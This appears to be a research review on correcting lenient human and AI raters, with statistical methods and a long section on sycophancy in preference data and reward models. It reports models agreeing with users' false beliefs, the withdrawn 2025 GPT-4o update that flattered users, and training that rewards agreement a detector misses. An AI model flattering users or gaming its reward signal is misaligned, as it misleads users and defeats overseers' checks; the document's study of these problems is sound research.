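*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) ranked AI judges by how closely their scores for 977 essays matched those of human graders. Adjusting for severity made several neighbors in the ranking swap places, but randomly shuffled corrections produced swaps at least as large. Severity did matter for the scores themselves. One could test the news summary ranking similarly, by shuffling the severity estimates among the raters and checking whether the systems move just as much.

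### When a rater's severity changes

Exam boards in England have long used a simpler adjustment called scaling. According to Sykes and colleagues, an examiner whose marks are too far from the senior examiner's usually cannot continue. In some exams, especially those with essays, the board instead keeps an examiner who is consistently generous or harsh, and subtracts or adds marks to compensate. The researchers' feedback experiment included 33 experienced examiners. In an earlier exam session, scaling had lowered the marks given by 18 of them for leniency and raised the marks given by only 3 for severity.

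If an examiner is generous in only part of the mark range, boards can scale that part, but only in ways that preserve the order of the scripts. Suppose an examiner is accurate up to 20 marks and two marks too generous above that. Subtracting two from every mark above 20 would turn a 21 into a 19, below a script that got 20. To avoid this, the board would have to phase in the deduction, for instance by turning both 21 and 22 into 20, which loses the difference between those two scripts.

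Scaling works only if the examiner stays equally generous throughout, so boards traditionally avoided giving feedback once marking was well under way. Suppose an examiner is 3 marks too generous on the first 50 scripts, receives feedback, and overcorrects to 1 mark too harsh on the next 50. The average error is +1. Subtracting 1 from every mark leaves the first 50 scripts 2 marks too high and the rest 2 marks too low, so two equally good scripts can still be 4 marks apart.

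A board that knows when the examiner marked each script can use a separate adjustment for each period, subtracting 3 from marks given before the feedback and adding 1 to marks given after it, but each estimate then rests on fewer seeded items. Some examiners' severity drifts even without feedback, so the time of each judgment is worth recording in any case.

The same conflict arises when people rate AI outputs. A developer that wants to adjust scores could give raters all their feedback during training and none while they score. If it gives feedback during scoring, it should estimate each rater's severity again afterward.

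### Estimating error rates from agreement

Pass/fail verdicts have no points to add or subtract. The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, instead uses the pattern of agreement between raters to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity. It doesn't need reference marks. The procedure, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out in full, goes roughly like this:

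1. Make a first guess at which outputs are good, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat that guess as the truth and estimate each rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the first guess, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three raters have the same error rates as the rater in the running example, and 60% of outputs are good, so the odds that an output is good start at 1.5. A pass from one of them multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375. A fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.60, or about 0.083, because these raters rarely fail good outputs. If two of them pass an output and one fails it, the odds are 1.5 × 2.375 × 2.375 × 0.083, or about 0.70. The output has only a 41% chance of being good, although a majority vote would pass it.

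The method can correct leniency that all the raters share, provided that their mistakes are independent. In that case, lenient raters often pass different bad outputs, and the method can estimate how lenient they are from their disagreements. It needs at least three raters, because with two there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of good outputs), but the four possible combinations of verdicts provide only three independent frequencies.

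*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which annotators had different error rates for the two kinds of item, as lenient raters do. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene was right on 88.1% of items and majority vote on 79.4%.

Dawid-Skene did much less well with real AI judges, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared it with majority vote on four benchmarks, using nine AI judges. It was 0.8 percentage points better on one benchmark, 1.3 points worse on another and about the same on the other two. On the benchmark where it did worst, all nine judges were wrong about 51 items. Some of these were ambiguous, since 22 of the 51 had no majority answer among the 100 people who labeled each item.

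Shared mistakes can even make a good rater look bad. Suppose two raters give identical verdicts on the 1,000 outputs in the running example, passing 160 bad ones, while a third rater makes no mistakes. The method fits the data perfectly by assuming that the two who agree are always right. By that standard, the third rater passes only 570 of the 730 outputs labeled good and fails 240 of the 270 labeled bad, for an estimated sensitivity of 0.78 and specificity of 0.89. Recalculating the verdicts with these estimates still marks those 160 bad outputs as good.

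When raters agree, the label may be correct or the raters may share a bias. *JABER* (2026) proposes a method that keeps both possibilities open while it collects more judgments, but those judgments help only if they come from someone who doesn't share the bias.

Reference marks are a more direct solution. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values for a Dawid-Skene analysis of two AI classifiers. Starting values alone may not be enough, because later rounds can drift towards whatever the classifiers agree on. Holding the known labels fixed in every round would be safer. With enough known labels, a developer can calculate each rater's error rates directly instead of inferring them from agreement.

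## Correcting an average pass rate

With a rater's sensitivity and specificity in hand, a developer can correct the rater's overall pass rate with one short formula.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

A lenient rater is like an imperfect screening test, so the correction comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and showed how to adjust it.

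The rater passes some good outputs and some bad ones, so

pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

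For the rater in the running example, this is (0.73 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.33 / 0.55 = 0.60, which is the true pass rate.

The middle equation shows why this works. The rater would pass 40% of outputs if all of them were bad and 95% if all were good. A pass rate of 73% is 33 points into that 55-point range, or 60% of the way.

Even a lenient rater's raw pass rate can be too low. For this rater, that happens when more than 89% of outputs are good; below that, the pass rate is too high. If 95% of outputs were good, the rater would pass only about 92%.

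A pass rate outside the range from 40% to 95% gives an impossible estimate. If the rater passed 35% of a new batch, the formula would give −9%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that this happens when the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed rate. Unless the batch is small enough for chance to explain the result, the error rates are probably wrong for that batch.

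### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate depends on three measured quantities, and each adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the pass rate among n rated outputs, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad reference items, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good ones. With 1,000 rated outputs and 100 reference items of each kind, the running example gives:

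| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.000197 | 26% |
| Specificity | 0.000384 | 51% |
| Sensitivity | 0.000171 | 23% |

The terms add up to 0.000752. Dividing by 0.55² and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.05, so the 95% range runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. The range for the raw pass rate is much narrower, 0.70 to 0.76, but doesn't contain the true rate.

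About three-quarters of the variance comes from the reference set. Rating ten times as many outputs would reduce the standard error only to 0.044, while quadrupling the reference set would reduce it to 0.033. Lee and colleagues also suggest using a small pilot to decide how many reference items of each kind to collect. In this example the best split is about 120 bad and 80 good, but using it would hardly change the standard error.

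A small reference set can make a corrected rate imprecise, as a medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was so large mainly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

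A developer can use the same algebra to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, as Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Noisy but Valid*. Suppose the limit is 25%. If exactly 25% of the model's outputs were bad, the rater in the running example would fail 18.75% of outputs. To limit the chance of wrongly certifying the model to 5%, the developer would need an observed failure rate below about 14.8%, given the same numbers of ratings and reference items. If the developer knew the rater's error rates exactly, an observed rate of 16.7% would be low enough.

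### When the rater can hardly tell good from bad

As sensitivity and specificity approach a sum of 1, the denominator approaches zero and small errors in the inputs become huge errors in the estimate. Suppose the rater's specificity is only 0.10, so they pass 95% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones. They would pass 93% of the outputs in the running example. With 100 bad reference items, the measured specificity could easily be off by 0.03:

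| Measured specificity | Estimated share of good outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0% |
| 0.10 (correct) | 60% |
| 0.13 | 75% |

If specificity were 0.05, the sum would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. The rater would pass 95% of outputs regardless of how many were good, so the pass rate would contain no information about quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, corrects the average without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

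1. Average the cheap ratings. In the running example, the pass rate is 0.73.
2. Choose a random sample of the same kind of output, say 200, and obtain both the rater's verdict and a reference mark for each.
3. Record an error of +1 for each bad output the rater passed, −1 for each good output they failed, and 0 for each correct verdict.
4. Average these errors. A typical sample would contain 32 wrong passes and 6 wrong fails, for a mean error of 26/200 = 0.13.
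5. Subtract the mean error from the pass rate: 0.73 − 0.13 = 0.60.

With graded scores, the error in step 3 is the rater's score minus the reference score.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the reference marks and uses the ratings to adjust for an unusually good or bad sample:

share of good outputs in the sample + λ × (pass rate in the large set − pass rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the lenient evaluators' verdicts. The best value depends on how well the verdicts predict quality. In the running example, 78% of passed outputs and 11% of failed ones are good, so each extra percentage point in the sample's pass rate predicts about 0.67 extra points in its share of good outputs. The best λ is lower, about 0.56, because the large set's pass rate is also uncertain.

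The table compares standard errors when the rater judges 1,000 outputs plus a random sample of 200 that also have reference marks. As before, 60% of outputs are good and sensitivity is 0.95.

| Specificity | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ | Reference marks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| 0.60 (running example) | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
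| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.158 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | 0.394 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

For the rater in the running example, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than ignoring the rater and averaging the 200 reference marks. PPI++ is more precise than either, but only matches the precision of averaging about 289 reference marks. Even with unlimited ratings from this rater, it would match only about 317. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a related limit, that correction can at best halve the number of reference marks needed if an AI judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates.

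### What each method assumes about the reference set

The table assumes the reference set is a random sample, but developers often choose seeded items deliberately. Suppose the reference set contains 100 good and 100 bad outputs, while 60% of normal outputs are good. The rater passes 135 of the 200, so the mean error is 0.675 − 0.50 = 0.175. Prediction-powered inference gives 0.73 − 0.175 = 0.555, which is too low. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is still 0.60, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the proportion of good items.

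The Rogan-Gladen estimate instead requires the rater's error rates to be the same on the reference set as in normal work. If the bad reference items have unusually obvious faults, the measured specificity might be 0.75 instead of 0.60. The estimate would then be 0.48/0.70, or about 0.69. Drawing the reference set at random from normal work avoids this because the sample includes subtle and obvious faults in their usual proportions.

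A developer that can get reference marks for a random sample should therefore usually use PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is useful when the only reference marks come from seeded items or earlier work, if the error rates measured there also hold for the outputs being evaluated.

### Tests on language model judges

Two papers at ICML 2026 tested these methods on language models that judge other models' outputs, using human labels as the reference marks. They recommend different methods, largely because they make different assumptions about the reference set.

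Lee and colleagues favor the Rogan-Gladen estimate because it still works when the share of good outputs differs between the reference set and the outputs being judged. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 reference items. Over 10,000 repetitions, about 95% of the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate. At all but a few true rates, intervals around the raw rate almost never did.

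They also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged answers from six 2023 models, and 10% of the human votes served as reference marks. The correction reduced the average error in the win rate for all six models, and 95% to 99% of the intervals contained the true win rate. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

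Lee and colleagues also worked out when the correction is more precise than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. Even with unlimited judgments, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise, and more often if the share of good outputs is far from half. According to their conference poster, none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition.

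*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a random reference sample. It proves that, with large samples, PPI++ has a smaller variance than ordinary prediction-powered inference, which has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. In simulations with 2,000 outputs and sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. The conference summary of the work more cautiously describes prediction-powered methods as "often, though not always" more reliable.

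They then compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models from 2025, using 414 to 494 human votes from Chatbot Arena for each pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as reference marks. Across 1,000 random splits, the methods produced 90% intervals of these average widths:

| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 |
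| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

Since a win rate must lie between 0 and 1, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were almost useless. PPI++ did much better, but it may not have reduced the number of human labels needed. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14 to 1.46, so their verdicts could add little information.

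### Comparing two models

Correcting two models' pass rates with the same error rates widens the gap between them but cannot change which one is ahead. In the running example, the gap grows by a factor of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If the rater is more lenient towards one model, using the same correction for both makes the comparison worse.

Suppose 60% of each model's outputs are good, but the rater's specificity is 0.40 for the more fluent model and 0.60 for the other. The pass rates are then 81% for the fluent model and 73% for the other. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.60 gives 74.5% and 60%, so the false gap grows from 8 points to 14.5.

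Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, compared with 1.38 for Qwen). The results for Gemma's lead were:

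| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgments | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate reference samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ clearly put the right model ahead, and even its interval did not contain the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and making weaker claims when either is low or differs between models. A shared correction can be wrong even when the judge's error rates are similar for both models. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in judge quality could have been chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

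If the difference in leniency comes from something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's pass rate, and averaging the results. Every group needs enough reference items for this to work.

### Fourteen lenient judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, shows how a very lenient judge can look accurate. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People checked all the feedback from six of the models. Checking the five that the researchers had added to an existing dataset took about 200 hours.

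Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. The low rejection rate was hard to see in their overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

Such leniency also hides differences between models. The share of valid feedback ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus, but a judge this lenient would pass about 93% of GPT-4's feedback and 95% of Claude 3 Opus's. The largest error by a single judge, however, was an underestimate of 17.6 points, 75.2% for a model whose true share of valid feedback was 92.8%.

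Voting helped only partly. After the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts, a majority vote was off by at most 4.8 points on the six checked models. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced the maximum error to 2.8 points. But more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could catch it.

The researchers therefore fitted the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen estimate to all the judges and models at once. The 14 judges' pass rates for 14 models provide 196 numbers, from which a regression estimates 42 unknowns: each model's true pass rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. With no human labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 points, because the regression could not separate the effect of lenient judges from that of good feedback. Human labels for one model made the regression about as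 accurate as the best vote. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

This last result is less impressive than it looks. The 1.2 is an average over six tests, each holding out one model, while the 2.8 for voting is the largest of six errors. Four of the six models had true rates between 92.8% and 93.5%, so guessing that each model's rate was the median of the other five would have been off by 1.8 points on average. The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which was badly wrong in Fiedler's biology comparison.

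### From model judges to human raters

The algebra is the same whether a person or a model gives the verdicts. Gao, Xu and colleagues applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to model judges earlier, in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024), and they note that researchers first developed models of annotator error for human annotators. The same method can correct for lenient human raters if their verdicts are treated as the cheap ratings and some are checked against reference marks. If an expert panel supplies those marks and wrongly passes 40 bad outputs, as in the earlier example, the corrected pass rate will be 64% instead of 60%.

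Human ratings also cost more. In the PPI++ example, 1,200 ratings add as much precision as about 89 extra reference marks. Collecting them just to estimate an average would be worthwhile only if a reference mark cost more than 13 times as much as a rating. The correction makes more sense when the developer has already collected the ratings for another purpose.

Raters' error rates can change, for instance after a model trains on their verdicts, so reference items should come from the same period as the work being corrected.

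With several raters, each rater's share of the reference items should match their share of the normal work. Suppose two raters have specificities of 0.40 and 0.80 and judge equal numbers of reference items, for an average of 0.60. If the more lenient rater does three-quarters of the normal work, the true average is 0.50. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and 60% good outputs, the raters pass 77% of outputs. Correcting with 0.60 then gives an estimate of about 67% good outputs instead of 60%.

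### Why single verdicts stay wrong

These methods correct the average but do not show which of the 730 passed outputs are bad. A developer who randomly kept 600 of the 730 to match the corrected total would still have about 132 bad outputs and would have discarded about 102 good ones.

The correction can still help a developer decide which types of task most need a second review. If the developer applies it to each type separately, with enough reference items for each, it shows which types probably have the most wrong passes.

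## Correcting preference data that rewards agreement or style

Correcting average scores for leniency is of little use for training a model, because developers usually train on annotators' choices between two answers. Constant leniency doesn't affect these choices, since it raises both answers equally, but a preference for agreement, length or neat formatting still biases them.

### From choices to rewards

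The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns choices into scores. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts log-odds into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

A reward model is usually a language model that reads a question and an answer and outputs r. The developer adjusts it until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

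Suppose a user believes something false, and an answer that corrects them deserves a reward 0.5 higher than one that agrees. If annotators' preference for agreement adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, the net log-odds favor that answer by 0.3, and annotators choose it 57% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score the agreeing answer 0.3 higher.

### How strongly annotators favor agreement

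In an early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the annotators' choices with a Bradley-Terry model that used these features in place of a learned reward. The model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

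No single feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on the chance that annotators preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but annotators also favored truthful answers.

When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. They fell further when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scored. But some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's actual training.

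More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed three datasets, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues used. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

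| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right, so agreeing is correct. The +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the worrying figure. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people in five countries to study diverse values, slightly preferred less agreeable answers to such claims.

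Even a weak preference can affect a trained model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

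OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the positive results. Testing whether users like a model has the same bias as a reward based on what they like.

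The people who rated ChatGPT's answers had also asked the questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that this makes the bias worse, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Chatbot Arena's voters also judge answers to their own questions, which is consistent with that dataset's high figure for invalid moral claims, though the three datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, having someone else judge the answers would remove part of the bias before any statistical correction.

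### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training on a biased reward makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the usual training goal of earning a high reward without moving too far from the base model, which is the model before this training. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets how hard training pushes toward high reward.

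Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the base model's answers to the question and Z is the average of e^(βr). Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr). If the base model agrees with probability p, the change equals

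p(1 − p)(m1 − m0) / Z

where m1 is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m0 is the average among correcting ones.

If β = 1, m1 = 3, m0 = 2 and p = 0.4, then Z is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. The change in the share of agreeing answers is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1/2.4 = 0.10, so training raises the share from 40% to 50%. If the base model almost never agreed, p(1 − p) would be close to zero and the same bias would barely change the share.

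When β is small, whether training increases or reduces agreement depends only on which group has the higher average reward, but at larger β a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 5. The agreeing answers have the higher average (1 against 0.5), so training with β = 0.1 increases agreement. With β = 1, m1 is about 2.7 and m0 about 15.7, so training reduces agreement.

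To trace the reward gap back to the annotators, Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them:

B = average of log[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones.

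B can be negative even if annotators usually choose agreement. For example, if they choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time in four out of five mixed pairs and 2% of the time in the fifth, where its error is glaring, they choose agreement 52% of the time overall, but B is about −0.28. Calculating B requires a probability for each pair, which a single vote can't provide, so a developer would need several votes per pair or a model that predicts votes.

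If the choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, a positive B may not be enough to give agreement the higher average reward. Suppose all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted model's probabilities on mixed pairs are off by ε on average. Agreement is then sure to have the higher average reward only if B is greater than ε/(δ(1 − δ)), which is about 0.22 when ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1.

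Shapira and colleagues then tested three open reward models on questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of N answers produced more agreement as N grew. On the other questions it produced less, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with wrong users more often than the version it started from.

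The 30% to 40% figure may not apply to leading companies' reward models, because the three tested models had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and deployed reward models are often much larger. The researchers also used different instructions to generate the two groups of answers, one of which told the model to support the user. The reward models may therefore have rewarded an encouraging style more than agreement itself.

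### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. They choose λ so that training does not raise the share of such answers above the base model's.

The formula follows from the earlier example. Subtracting λ from an answer's reward multiplies its e^(βr) by e^(−βλ), so the share of agreeing answers after training becomes

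p × e^(−βλ) × m1 / [p × e^(−βλ) × m1 + (1 − p) × m0]

This equals p when e^(−βλ) × m1 = m0. Solving for λ gives (1/β) log(m1/m0). If m1 is already no larger than m0, training doesn't increase agreement and no penalty is necessary, so

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m1/m0)}

For β = 1, m1 = 3 and m0 = 2, the penalty is log(1.5), or about 0.41. It reduces the weight of agreeing answers from 3 to 2, which keeps their share at 40%. Both averages depend on β, so a developer who trains harder has to recalculate the penalty.

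This penalty produces the model closest to what uncorrected training would have produced, among all models that meet the limit on agreement. Closeness here is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer to a question by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the reward model ranks agreeing answers against each other, or corrections against each other. For example, if the reward model ranked a clear correction above a muddled one before the penalty, it still does afterward.

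The penalty is zero when the user is right, so the model still earns the full reward for agreeing. But the penalty only stops training from making the model more sycophantic, so if the base model already agrees with 40% of false beliefs, the corrected model will too.

Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take a lot of computation and might not generalize to new questions, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that limits agreement on average. They prove that their correction is minimal but do not test it in training. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward before picking the highest-scoring of several answers. Nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

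The developer has to know whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees with the user, but neither is always clear. For example, one test question was "What is your favorite color?", with the user suggesting blue.

Answers can also agree indirectly, for example by mentioning only the facts that suit the user. Suppose a detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers in the example. With a penalty of 0.41 on the ones it catches, agreement rises from 40% to about 42%, and the share of agreeing answers that escape detection grows from 20% to 27%. Training harder would increase that share further, because agreeing in ways the detector misses gets a higher reward.

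Current detectors are fairly good on ordinary answers. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 answers, but they did not test it on a model being trained against it.

### Adding style terms to the preference model

Public chatbot rankings handle length and formatting differently. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, with one strength for each AI model instead of a reward for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organization then running the site added style to this model:

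log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (difference in style)

The fit estimates the strengths and γ together, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths. LMSYS measured how the two answers differed in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the answers' combined total, because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

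| Feature | Effect with all four features | Effect without length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

An effect of 0.249 means that a one-unit increase in the rescaled difference raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%. Adding length to the model shrank the effect of lists by almost three-quarters, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for longer answers. A developer who corrected for lists alone would have overestimated their effect.

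After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Arena, as the site is now called, later added tone and emoji counts to the model. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then dropped in the rankings, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama result is a useful check on the correction because its maker had tuned that version to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

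To use this method in training, a developer could fit a reward model together with style terms, then leave them out when scoring new answers. The rankings don't show how well that would work. LMSYS compared the raw and corrected rankings with each other, not with reference marks, so the results show how much style matters to voters but not whether the corrected order is more accurate.

### Adding training pairs that penalize a feature

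Another approach changes the preference model's data rather than the model itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. To measure a reward model's bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two versions so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. People also judged 100 such pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair.

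To correct the bias, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added the feature to the answer that annotators had rejected. They then trained four reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature. The table shows the average changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Reward models choose the version with the feature | Reward models disagree with most people |
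|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would explain. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same, and training against length, jargon and vagueness together lowered them by about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call RewardBench a coarse measure, so it could have missed smaller losses in general quality.

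They attribute the slight rises for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, because the reward models did not favor these features more than people did. Their training pairs make overcorrection likely because the feature always appears in the losing answer, so the model can learn to penalize it instead of ignoring it. Adding the feature to the preferred answer in half of the pairs might avoid this, though they did not try it.

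Disagreement with people is also a poor test of a reward model when people have the bias. In the controlled pairs, people chose the more sycophantic version about half the time. If they should have chosen it less often, a reward model that now agrees with them less may have improved.

### When agreement and length are deserved

Agreement, length and structure, like fluency, sometimes reflect real quality, so correcting for any of them risks removing useful signal. For agreement, the loss depends on how often users are right.

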